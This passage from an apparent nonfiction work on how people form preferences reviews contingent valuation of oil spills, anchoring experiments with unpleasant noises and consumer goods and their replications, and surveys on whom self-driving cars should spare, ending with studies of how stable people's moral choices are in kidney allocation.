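In an earlier experiment by Diamond, Hausman and Gregory Leonard, people offered little or nothing more to protect three areas from logging than others offered to protect one. But people who were told that one or two areas were already protected offered just as much for the next one as others had offered for the first. Diminishing value can't explain both results, because it would have lowered the offers for the next area too. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed such a test of consistency, and concluded that the method was unsuitable for assessing damage.

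Meanwhile, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing rules for oil spill claims, had asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to assess contingent valuation. The panel reported in 1993 that the method could provide useful evidence of lost passive use, including in court, if researchers followed strict guidelines. These called for in-person interviews with a random sample, a yes-or-no vote at a stated cost, an accurate description of the programme, cautious design and checks that respondents had understood. The Alaska survey already met most of these requirements.

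The panel also set a condition that the Alaska survey had not directly tested, since everyone in it heard about the same spill. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) point out in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the panel would call a survey unreliable if it showed "Inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". The bird study was one of the few studies the panel mentioned.

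Some of the panel's advice had little evidence behind it. The panel preferred yes-or-no votes to open questions, partly because people are used to choosing at a fixed price. But Baron describes a large survey by the economist Daniel McFadden in which people who named their own figure offered 57 per cent more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one, while people who answered yes or no offered only 34 per cent more. The yes-or-no answers even implied a higher value for one area than for three areas that included it.

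Richard Carson, who had led the Alaska survey, replied to the critics in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*. Diamond and Hausman had said that almost no one outside their own side had tested for scope with separate groups of people. Carson found more than 30 such tests, and in most of them people offered more money for a larger programme. This refutes the claim that people always ignore quantity. It doesn't show that their answers pass the adding-up test, because a person can offer slightly more for a much larger programme and still fail it.

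The tests also give conflicting results. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) compared offers for a group of species with offers for only some of them. Separate groups of people offered significantly more for the larger set, but when the same people valued both sets, the difference was not significant. The opposite result would be easier to explain, since people who see both sets can compare them.

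After BP's Deepwater Horizon well released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US government paid for a new survey on the Alaska model. The researchers included Kevin Boyle, who had worked on the bird study for Exxon, and Carson. They published the results in *Science* in 2017. Some respondents read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation, and others also read about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, young fish and sea turtles. Households would pay an average of at least $136 to prevent the shorter list of injuries and $153 to prevent the longer one. Multiplying $153 by the number of households gave $17.2 billion. BP had by then settled the government's claims for damage to natural resources for up to $8.8 billion.

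People who read the longer list offered about an eighth more. The panel did not say how large a difference would be "adequate". An eighth could be right if the extra injuries add little to what people mind about the spill. But the results would look much the same if people were mainly saying that a disaster of this kind should never happen again. Desvousges and two co-authors have proposed criteria for an adequate difference, and Chapman and colleagues dispute them.

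Researchers know more about the accuracy of surveys on ordinary goods. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study, Boyle cites a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical offers with real payments. The median overstatement was 35 per cent. But researchers can make this comparison only for things they can sell, and nobody can sell the prevention of an oil spill to one household at a time. Boyle also describes a shift towards experiments in which people choose between several programmes of different sizes. Answers in these experiments tend to be more sensitive to scope, though it is not clear whether comparing programmes reveals a concern with quantity or prompts people to show one.

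### Architects of value

Gregory and colleagues think both sides had the wrong aim. They want survey designers to help people build values, as architects would, rather than dig for existing ones, as archaeologists would. If people have no dollar value for a lake, asking more carefully won't reveal one. Gregory and colleagues also object to asking citizens what they would pay when the law requires the polluter to pay. In one survey on air quality, 35 per cent of people refused to name a sum or offered zero, although their other answers showed they cared a lot about the air.

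They propose that an analyst help people to build a value in stages, with a method from decision analysis called multi-attribute utility theory. For a chemical spill in Lake Michigan, it would work like this:

1. The analyst lists every kind of damage that matters to people. Scientists supply the facts, such as how many fish died. Between three and ten small groups with different interests in the lake, such as environmental campaigners and local businesses, say what matters to them about those facts.
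2. Each group scores every kind of damage from 0 to 100 over a fixed range, and gives each kind a weight. The analyst checks the answers for consistency. If a group thinks the worst damage to scenery is twice as bad as the worst damage to wildlife, and that this is four times as bad as the worst damage to fishing, it should agree that the scenery counts eight times as much as the fishing.
3. The analyst multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into dollars, using some part of the damage whose price is known.
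4. The analyst varies the scores and weights to see how much the total changes.

Suppose a group gives wildlife a weight of 0.5, scenery 0.3 and fishing 0.2, and scores the damage at 40, 60 and 50. The total is

$$0.5\times 40+0.3\times 60+0.2\times 50=48$$

Fishing contributes 10 of these points. If the fishing industry lost $5 million, each point is worth $500,000 and the whole spill cost $24 million.

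People don't have to convert pity for a bird into dollars in one step or decide who should pay. They also see a range of quantities, and Gregory and colleagues find it hard to believe that anyone would give 2,000 and 4,000 dead fish the same score after seeing both numbers.

But the analyst then has a lot of influence over the answer. If the group moves a weight of just 0.1 from fishing to wildlife, a change it might hardly notice, the total falls from 48 to 47 points. Fishing now contributes only 5 points, so each point is worth $1 million and the estimated cost of the spill nearly doubles, to $47 million. Gregory and colleagues recommend using several known prices for the conversion, which would reduce this problem but leave the analyst to reconcile them.

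The analyst can also shape the result on purpose. When groups reach different totals, Gregory and colleagues suggest that the analyst go back and ask whether each group could accept small changes that would bring the totals closer. They admit that their method, like every other, affects the values it elicits, and that they can't know exactly how. They defend it by pointing out that the analyst records every step, so critics can see what went into the total and challenge it. Those records make the process fairer, but the analyst may still have influenced the final figure more than the public did.

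Baron is more hopeful about measuring what people already value. Someone may care about wild animals but be unable to price an oil spill because they don't know what oil does to sea otters and have to guess. An analyst who supplies the missing facts helps that person apply a standard they already held. This is close to Fischhoff's account of basic values. Two teams could test how far it is true by each helping a similar group of citizens construct a value for the same spill. If the teams reached similar totals, the citizens' basic values would have settled most of the answer. If one team reached $24 million and the other $47 million, the $23 million difference would probably come from how the teams constructed the values.

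### Opinions on storing carbon underground

In the 2000s, Dutch psychologists Marjolein de Best-Waldhober, Dancker Daamen and colleagues tried a simpler kind of assisted judgment on carbon capture and storage, which most people knew nothing about. The technology traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and pumps it underground. The researchers found that many people would give an opinion on it in an ordinary survey even if they said they knew nothing about it. Small amounts of irrelevant information changed these opinions, and so did the person's mood. The researchers called them pseudo-opinions, and most were probably close to non-attitudes. Ana's 35 could easily be a pseudo-opinion too.

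The researchers gave another sample, of 995 people, a much longer questionnaire. It described what experts expected from six forms of the technology, and people judged how good or bad each consequence was before giving an overall opinion. On the whole, they were willing to accept large-scale use of all six. People had reasons for these opinions, but they based them on consequences that experts had selected, and a different list might have led to different opinions.

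In 2010 the Dutch government cancelled a plan to store carbon dioxide under the town of Barendrecht, where residents had strongly opposed it. People can accept a technology in general and reject it under their own houses without contradicting themselves. But anyone who had used the survey to predict Barendrecht's reaction would have been wrong.

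## Payment for hearing an unfamiliar noise

People in the oil spill surveys had to price something they had only read about. A defender of stored preferences could say that these respondents lacked information, and that people who had experienced a thing would know what it was worth to them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) with an unpleasant, high-pitched scream played over headphones.

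The noise suited the experiment because people could listen to a sample and know exactly what they would have to put up with. Nobody buys or sells such noises, so people couldn't answer by recalling a market price. Earlier research had found that people's reactions to annoying sounds change little over time, so the experimenters could repeat the same experience many times.

### Ten cents or fifty

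In the main experiment, 132 people, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), heard the noise for 30 seconds. The experimenters asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and asked a second group the same question about 50 cents. These amounts were the anchors. A third group got no such question. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. They went through the three lengths three times, for a total of nine trials.

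After each answer, the computer drew a price at random between 5 cents and a dollar. If it was higher than the person's own price, the person heard the noise and received the computer's price. If it was lower, the person heard no noise and received no money. Like the selling rule in Las Vegas, this procedure rewards people for naming their true price.

| Question at the start | Average demand | Noises heard, out of nine | Average earnings |
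|---|---|---|---|
| Would you listen again for 50 cents? | 60 cents | 2.8 | $1.53 |
| Would you listen again for 10 cents? | 40 cents | 4.5 | $2.16 |
| None | 44 cents | 4.1 | $2.06 |

The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, so the high anchor did most of the work.

Within each group, people sensibly asked for more money to listen to the noise for longer. On average, they asked for 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. The ratios between a person's prices for the different lengths were about the same whichever anchor they had seen.

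Demands fell somewhat after the first round, but Ariely and colleagues found no sign that the groups were moving closer together over the nine trials. In another experiment, groups of six to eight students were given anchors of 10 cents or a dollar, then bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening to the noise. Bids converged within each group, but the groups with different anchors stayed apart. For a minute of noise, students who had started with 10 cents asked for 67 cents on average, and those who had started with a dollar asked for $2.11. This result is hard to reconcile with the discovered preference hypothesis, since the students bid repeatedly for real money, received feedback and knew exactly what the product was.

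A shift in the prices people state is usually weak evidence that they construct their preferences, but here the stated price determined whether a person heard the noise and was paid. A person who asks for 60 cents turns down the noise when it comes with 50 cents, and a person who asks for 40 accepts it. The anchor therefore changed whether people preferred the noise with some money or silence without it.

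### Coherent arbitrariness

Ariely and colleagues found the same thing with ordinary products. They showed 55 business students six items, including a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine and a box of chocolates. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would buy each item for that many dollars, and then named the most they would pay. The students knew they might have to buy something at a price based on their answers.

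Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. These averages are rough because each fifth had only about eleven students, but offers rose with the digits for all six items. More than 95 per cent of the students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

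Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. The general level of a person's prices is arbitrary, because an irrelevant number can greatly change it, but the differences between the prices are coherent, because they follow quality, quantity or duration as one would expect.

They explain it with ranges. Suppose a student would accept any price from $5 to $30 as reasonable for the ordinary wine, and any price from $10 to $50 for the better one. Her digits are 25, so she has to decide whether to buy the ordinary wine for $25. Her range doesn't settle this, but she has to answer, and for whatever reason she says yes. That answer becomes a precedent. If the ordinary wine is worth at least $25, the better one must be worth more, and she will price both accordingly. Another student with the same ranges and the digits 08 could settle on $10 and $15, and would be just as consistent.

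An economist who saw only one of these students' answers would find nothing wrong, because the student's prices rise with quality and never contradict each other. Ariely and colleagues cite an old argument by the economist Gary Becker that even shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would buy less of a product when its price rose. People would give orderly answers if they drew on a stored value, but also if they invented their first answer and remembered it. To tell these apart, a researcher has to vary something irrelevant before the first answer and compare different people.

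An experiment with longer noises and higher pay shows how much can depend on the first answer. Ninety students used three digits of their social security numbers as an anchor price between $0 and $9.99. Some then priced the noises from shortest to longest, and others started with the longest.

| Length of noise | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
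| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups wanted more for longer noises. But people who started with the longest noise asked for slightly less to hear 300 seconds of noise than the other group asked for 100 seconds. The two groups' first prices were fairly close together, even though the noises were very different lengths, and each group then adjusted up or down from its first price.

The first amount people considered also affected their prices more than later amounts did. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises and answered a hypothetical question about each before pricing it. For half of them, the amounts in the questions rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents, and for the rest they fell from 90 to 50 to 10. By the time they priced the third noise, everyone had considered the same three amounts. Those who had begun with 10 cents asked for 45 cents to hear it, and those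 who had begun with 90 asked for 63, even though each group had just considered the other's starting amount.

The ninety students also ranked the noise against ten other annoyances by unpleasantness. On average they placed it second, just behind missing a bus by a few seconds and ahead of buying spoiled milk, and the anchors had no detectable effect on this ranking. Like the jurors in Texas, the students seem to have had a steadier sense of how bad something was than of what it was worth in dollars.

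Another experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond money. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people in Berkeley, who had sampled both options, to choose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink and listening to the noise. No money was involved in the choice. People who had first considered one minute of noise were willing to endure an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes were willing to endure 162. They apparently lacked a fixed rate for trading one unpleasant experience for another, just as the gamblers in Las Vegas may have lacked one for trading chips against odds.

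### Paying to hear poetry, or being paid

In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer has to paint a fence and persuades his friends that it is a treat, so they pay him for a turn. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked if people can be unsure whether an experience is even good or bad.

Ariely told 146 of his students that he would read aloud from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* for 15 minutes. He asked about half of them whether they would pay $2 to attend, and 3 per cent said yes. He asked the rest whether they would attend if he paid them $2, and 59 per cent said yes. All of them then learned that the reading would be free, and could ask for an email with the time and place. Of the students who had been asked about paying, 35 per cent wanted to come, compared with 8 per cent of those who had been asked about being paid.

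In a second experiment, MIT students priced poetry readings of one, three and six minutes. Students who were first asked about paying $10 offered money on average, and more for a longer reading. Those who were first asked about receiving $10 demanded money, and also more for a longer reading. Each group was consistent, but they differed on whether extra minutes of poetry were a benefit or a burden.

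The students might have taken the question as a hint, since a professor who offers money presumably expects the reading to be dull. In a third experiment, Ariely therefore read a sample for about a minute before the students answered. The last digit of each student's social security number decided which question they answered, and both questions were printed on the same sheet, so everyone could see that the assignment was arbitrary. Afterwards, 49 per cent of those who had considered paying were willing to attend for free, compared with 9 per cent of those who had considered being paid.

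This is a reversal in the strict sense, since many people's preference between attending and staying away flipped while the reading stayed the same. But both groups in the third experiment needed some payment to attend on average, $1.13 in one and $4.46 in the other, so the question made the most difference to people who were nearly indifferent. The experimenters also deliberately chose an ambiguous experience, and they accept that some experiences are plainly good or plainly bad. An opening question would not have made many students pay for a plainly bad one, such as a broken arm.

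Ana's language could easily be as ambiguous as the poetry. If the interviewer had first asked how much the town should pay for the language, she might have thought of it as a benefit and rated it 60. If the first question had been how much compensation the parents deserved, she might have said 25. In either case, her later answers could have been consistent with the first.

### Attempts to repeat the results

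Later experiments have mostly found weaker effects, and some have found none. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports very weak anchoring for market goods and none for lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2013) questions the result for unpleasant noises.

They also explain why a striking first result deserves caution. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 10 are true. If their experiments detect a true effect 80 per cent of the time and report a false one 5 per cent of the time, they will announce 8 true effects and 4 or 5 false ones, so about 64 per cent of the announcements will be right. Replication helps a great deal. Of the effects that also pass one independent test of the same quality, about 97 per cent are true.

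Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) ran the largest single test of a random anchor, in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*. Each of 316 people in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, and said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price. They then named the lowest price they would accept. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

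By contrast, *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports clear anchoring in all three of its new experiments with consumer products. The table compares the main studies, using figures that Ioannidis and colleagues compiled. A ratio of 1 means the anchor made no difference.

| Study | What people priced | People per experiment | Price after high anchors divided by price after low ones |
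|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Consumer products | 55 | 1.71 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Consumer products, as buyers | 78 | 0.99 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Consumer products | 117 | 1.30 |
| Maniadis and Tufano | Unpleasant noise | 116 | 1.29 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Wine | 316 | 1.05 |

Ioannidis and colleagues think the results differ because some anchors look informative. In an earlier experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, about a third of the participants said they had thought their social security number was informative about the item's value. Ioannidis and colleagues pooled 19 papers that used real incentives and found a sizeable effect for anchors that people could take as informative, but none for openly random ones. On this view, people too readily believe that a number is informative, but a number they recognize as meaningless does not distort their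 preferences.

The explanation is plausible but uncertain. All the evidence on openly random anchors came from two papers, one by Ioannidis and colleagues and one by Fudenberg and colleagues. Yoon and colleagues compared social security digits with numbers that students drew from a shuffled deck of cards, and the cards had just as strong an effect. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that the students' instructions did not rule out a link between the card and the price. But if people treated the anchors as information, it is also hard to see why the first of three counted for so much more than the last.

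Yoon and colleagues offer the partial explanation that anchors have more effect when they fall among the prices people would consider anyway. If nobody would pay more than $20 for a box of chocolates, anchors of $40 and $90 are both too high. The anchors in the study by Fudenberg and colleagues overlapped least with what people were willing to pay, but Yoon and colleagues found that this accounts for only a small part of the difference.

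*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies from 24 articles. The average correlation between the anchor and the price was 0.27, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.34. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in prices that the anchor explains, which here is about 7 per cent. For the keyboard in the original experiment, the correlation was 0.52, so the anchor explained 27 per cent of the variation.

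Even 7 per cent may be too high for the kind of anchor that matters most here. In the 23 studies with explicitly random anchors, the average correlation was 0.21, or about 4 per cent of the variation. Using only the 19 studies for which Li and colleagues had complete raw data, with the weights from their simpler model, lowers the average to about 0.10, or 1 per cent. Most of these studies are from 2010 or later, and effects have tended to shrink over the years. Real incentives made no clear difference. A newer meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers anchoring in general, not only prices.

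An anchor can explain a small share of the variation in offers and still change the average offer by a large amount. People differ widely in what they would pay for a keyboard, for reasons such as income and need, so even a strong influence explains only part of the variation. In the first two experiments by Yoon and colleagues, each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average offer by 19 to 23 cents. At that rate, students who drew 90 would offer $15 to $18 more on average than students who drew 10.

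The replications support a weaker version of the original claim. People buying or selling familiar things often have a rough price in mind that a throw of the dice will not change, so the idea that nobody has stored prices looks wrong. But these prices can still change. After trading with one another, the participants in Amsterdam moved their valuations of the wine towards those of their trading group, and the average distance from the group's mean fell from €2.06 to €1.64.

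Unprecedented outcomes are at the other end of the range. Ioannidis and colleagues found that anchors that could seem informative had larger effects for unfamiliar goods than for familiar ones. When an interviewer asks Ana whether the language, which she has never encountered, deserves more than 70 points, the number seems to come from someone who knows about it.

### Which kinds of experience steady a preference

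Repeating the noise did not remove the anchor's effect, but people do seem to acquire firm tastes. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) tried to find out which part of experience makes tastes firm. They also used unpleasant noises, which differed in loudness, length and the number of points people earned for listening. Points were worth money, and louder noises generally earned more points.

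They gave 84 students one of four kinds of preparation:

- reading descriptions of 20 noises
- reading the descriptions and hearing the noises
- making 20 easy choices between two noises that were identical except that one earned more points, and hearing the one they chose
- making 20 hard choices, in which a noise that was better in one way was worse in another, and hearing the one they chose

All the students then made 45 choices, one for each pair of ten new noises, and finally divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they liked each. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice contradicted these ratings.

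In the three groups that had not made hard choices, contradictions became less common over the 45 choices. The group that had made hard choices showed no significant trend. Hoeffler and Ariely take this to mean that its preferences had already settled during the preparation. The evidence for this is modest, because the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of contradictions.

The difference in confidence was much clearer. Students who had made easy choices felt surest of their later preferences, and those who had made hard choices felt least sure. The first group had learned nothing from the easy choices about how much noise they would put up with for an extra point, but they may have come to think the whole task was simple. A person's confidence in a rating is therefore a poor guide to whether the rating is stable.

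In a further experiment, 39 students chose repeatedly among microwave ovens that differed in price, size and power. Between the first six choices and the last six, the share that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60 to 49 per cent, and the students decided faster. Someone choosing at random among three ovens would contradict the ratings about 67 per cent of the time, so the students began only slightly better than chance. Part of the improvement may come from timing. The later choices were made closer to the final ratings, so they would also have matched better if the students' tastes had simply drifted during the session.

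Ana was in the same position as the students who only read descriptions. Before asking for her ratings, an interviewer could give her some hard choices, such as one between a language that delights the children but excludes their grandparents and one that bores the children but lets the whole family talk. That would probably make her ratings more consistent, and might make her less sure of them.

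Hoeffler and Ariely add that experience can change a preference as well as stabilize it. Most people dislike their first sip of beer, start with sweeter and lighter kinds, and come to prefer bitter ones. If asked early on, they could have expressed a sincere and consistent dislike of the beer they would later order.

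## Self-driving cars that must choose whom to spare

People can't settle their views on whom a self-driving car should kill through repeated experience, as they can their taste in beer, because almost nobody has been near such a decision. In 2016 an international group of researchers began asking the public about these decisions on a website called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports 39.61 million answers from more than 2 million people in 233 countries and territories.

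### Forty million forced choices

Each visitor to the website saw a car whose brakes had just failed. It would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals and pets. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. They couldn't tell the car to choose at random or to ignore who the characters were.

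Visitors answered 13 dilemmas per session. Twelve focused on the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species or number, with two for each, and the other was entirely random. The website also randomly varied which group the car would hit if it stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

Because these features varied independently, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of one by averaging over the rest, a technique called conjoint analysis. For age, the effect is

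$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared}\mid\text{young}) - P(\text{spared}\mid\text{old}) = 0.49$$

Exactly one group survives each dilemma, so the probabilities of sparing the young and sparing the old add up to 1. Visitors therefore spared the young about 75 per cent of the time and the old about 25 per cent.

The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had a moderate preference for pedestrians who crossed legally, and weaker ones for women, fit people and people of high status. They cared little about whether the car had to swerve, or whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers.

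If visitors had clicked at random, every effect would have been close to zero, so most of these answers reflected some attitude. Some of those attitudes clearly existed before people visited the website. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and those from countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers. But a person can have firm attitudes to age, status and the law without having considered what a machine should do about them. Awad and colleagues describe their data as a record of preferences from before self-driving cars were on the road, and accept that these may change once the cars start killing real people. They also warn that the visitors, who were volunteers, may not represent their countries.

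### An option to treat people equally

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray doubted that people wanted cars to rank human lives at all. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, chosen to roughly match each country's population. They asked about one rule at a time, such as whether programmers should make cars kill elderly people to save children, or the reverse, instead of showing accidents. Of the respondents, 1,129 had to pick one of the two options, while the other 1,223 could also say that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

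When people had to choose whom to save, their choices followed the same pattern as the Moral Machine's, and 87.7 per cent chose to save women over men. When they could choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent chose it between men and women, and 77.3 per cent chose it between people of different ages. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of lives.

The two forced-choice formats showed preferences in the same direction, but not always of the same strength. If 87.7 per cent of people save women, the difference in probability between saving women and saving men is 0.877 − 0.123, or about 0.75, yet the Moral Machine found only a weak preference for women. This is probably because visitors to the website could also consider who was jaywalking and whether the car would have to swerve, while Bigman and Gray's participants could consider only gender.

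In a second study, of 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers. In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 people preferred a car that considered things like the number of victims to one that also considered who the victims were.

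Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars.

Someone who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men third will choose to save women when forced to pick, and will choose equal treatment when it is available. This is not a preference reversal, because the person can have held the same ranking for years. Suppose an interviewer asks Ana which of two towns should get an AI-made language, and she picks the one with more children. She might have chosen "neither" if it had been an option. Her answer would still be sincere, but it would not reveal that she wanted no such language anywhere.

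Collecting more forced choices may not solve this problem. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that equal treatment can depend on a car's whole policy rather than any single decision. A car that spares a woman today may be treating the sexes equally if it spares a man tomorrow, so a person can't express a preference for equal treatment by judging one accident. Flanigan and Si prove that a researcher can't identify the most extreme priorities of this kind from comparisons of single cases, even if the researcher suspects that they exist.

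### The reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that the way people are asked can change the results, but argue that the new method has a bias of its own. The first two options in Bigman and Gray's main study contain the word "kill", while the third speaks only of treating lives "equally", which they argue makes it more attractive. They suggest that an equally accurate third option would be for the car to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray's own second study supports this objection about framing. When the third option mentioned killing, the share of people choosing it was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. For age, it fell from 77.3 to 61.1 per cent.

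Part of that drop could have another cause, because the second study used a different online panel and surveyed only Americans. Even if the wording caused all of it, large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status.

Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors to the Moral Machine could have ignored age by deciding on some other basis. If millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared. This is true, but those visitors would have had to think of a substitute rule and follow it consistently. A visitor who wanted equality above all, but leaned slightly towards saving children, could easily have clicked on the children every time.

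The reply's main new evidence comes from an unpublished part of the website. After 13 decisions, visitors could choose to see a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The slider for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and people who wanted the car to treat both equally could leave or move the slider to the middle. No wording made the middle sound attractive. Of the visitors who saw the page, more than 99 per cent (585,531) moved at least one slider.

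The most common slider position was away from the middle for species, number of lives, age and obedience to the law, confirming the strong preferences from the dilemmas. It was in the middle for gender, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians versus passengers, where the dilemmas had shown weak preferences. The two methods clearly disagreed only about social status. Visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas, but on the sliders they mostly asked for equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices in the dilemmas revealed an implicit bias, and that people would be unhappy if cars acted on it.

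However, each slider started at the website's estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices that person had just made, and this starting point may have anchored their answer. Awad and colleagues also looked separately at people who had moved a given slider, but an anchor still influences people who move away from it. For status, the anchor would have pulled people away from equality, which makes their move to the middle more convincing. For age, it would have pulled them towards saving the young, so that result is less secure.

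Awad and colleagues say that the two methods may measure one stable set of preferences differently, or may draw out "different facets of fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". They don't claim that their method found the true preferences.

### What equal treatment could mean

A car with failed brakes can't follow an instruction to treat two people equally until someone specifies what equal treatment means. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that most people want impartiality. They take the term from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who calls a choice impartial in some respect if a certain kind of consideration doesn't influence it. If a car is impartial with respect to gender, for example, its choice doesn't depend on whether a potential victim is a man or a woman.

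Impartiality therefore rules out some ways of deciding, but the car still needs a rule. It could choose at random, alternate between the two kinds of victim, or stay on course. Staying on course is impartial, but it gives a woman who happens to be in the car's path no chance of survival, so someone who understands equality as equal chances would object. Giving everyone an equal chance can also lead to more deaths. When one option kills three people and the other kills one, a coin toss is as likely to kill the three as the one.

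Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each person answered every dilemma three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option. When the rule was to stay on course, people chose it 76 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for picking at random and 61 per cent for alternating. Across the three rules, they chose the impartial option 90 per cent of the time for gender, 74 for status and 41 for age.

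The popularity of staying on course is surprising, because visitors to the Moral Machine could have followed the same rule but showed only a weak preference for it. This may be because the samples were very different and the website gave people many other things to consider. But it is also possible that the rule appeals to people mainly when someone suggests it as a way of being fair, in which case part of the valuation would come from the question.

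### Which preferences survive a change of format

The table compares the answers about personal features. The third column uses Bigman and Gray's second study, whose wording was less flattering to equality.

| Feature | Moral Machine dilemmas | Bigman and Gray, reworded | Most common slider position | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women, weakly | 93% ignore it | Equal | 90% impartial |
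| Fitness | Fit people, weakly | 89% ignore it | Equal | Not asked |
| Social status | High status | 85% ignore it | Equal | 74% impartial |
| Age | Young, strongly | 61% ignore it | Favours the young | 41% impartial |
| Obeying the law | Law-abiding, moderately | 53% spare the law-abiding | Favours the law-abiding | Not asked |

Most people want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status when they are given that option. The preference for saving more lives was consistent across the dilemmas, the sliders and Bigman and Gray's first study. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared written dilemmas with virtual reality and also found that the number of victims outweighed most other factors. The preference for people over pets appeared in the dilemmas and the sliders, but Bigman and Gray did not ask about it.

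Age is the exception, because the majority wants the car to save the young in some question formats and to ignore age in others. Some of this variation is consistent with stored preferences, since a person can like equal treatment in general and dislike a car that alternates between killing children and killing pensioners. But the preference never reversed to favour the old. In the experiment by Paulo and colleagues, 59 per cent of answers favoured the young, 41 per cent favoured the impartial rule, and none favoured the elderly. People seem to have already believed that a child's death is worse than an old person's, but not to have had a view on whether a machine should act on that belief.

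The preference for saving more lives may also depend on seeing both groups together, as people do in all these formats. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge two actions, directly killing a person to save many others and indirectly killing a person to save a few. People who judged each action separately rated the direct killing as worse, but people who saw both rated it as better. The reversal also appeared when the same participants judged the actions both ways. Like the number of entries in Hsee's dictionary, the number of lives saved may count for less when people have nothing to compare it with. Someone who reads a news report about a single crash may therefore care less about the numbers than the Moral Machine results suggest.

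Landy and colleagues also found that preferences reversed depending on how people answered. People were more likely to favour the direct killing in a matching task, like the one with the road safety programmes, than when they chose between the actions or rated them. These reversals are true failures of procedure invariance, and they are stronger evidence against stored moral preferences than the dispute over self-driving cars is.

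### The same patients on another day

All the comparisons so far are between different questions. If people had firm moral preferences, they should at least give the same answer when asked the same question again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people the same questions on different days about which of two patients should receive a kidney when only one is available. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it.

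Fewer than 50 people took part in each of those studies. In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of imaginary patients, who differed in eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past drinking and violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers changed the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left so that people would not recognise the repeated pairs.

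On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would do so about 34 to 38 per cent of the time over six to ten repetitions, so these answers were far from random. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

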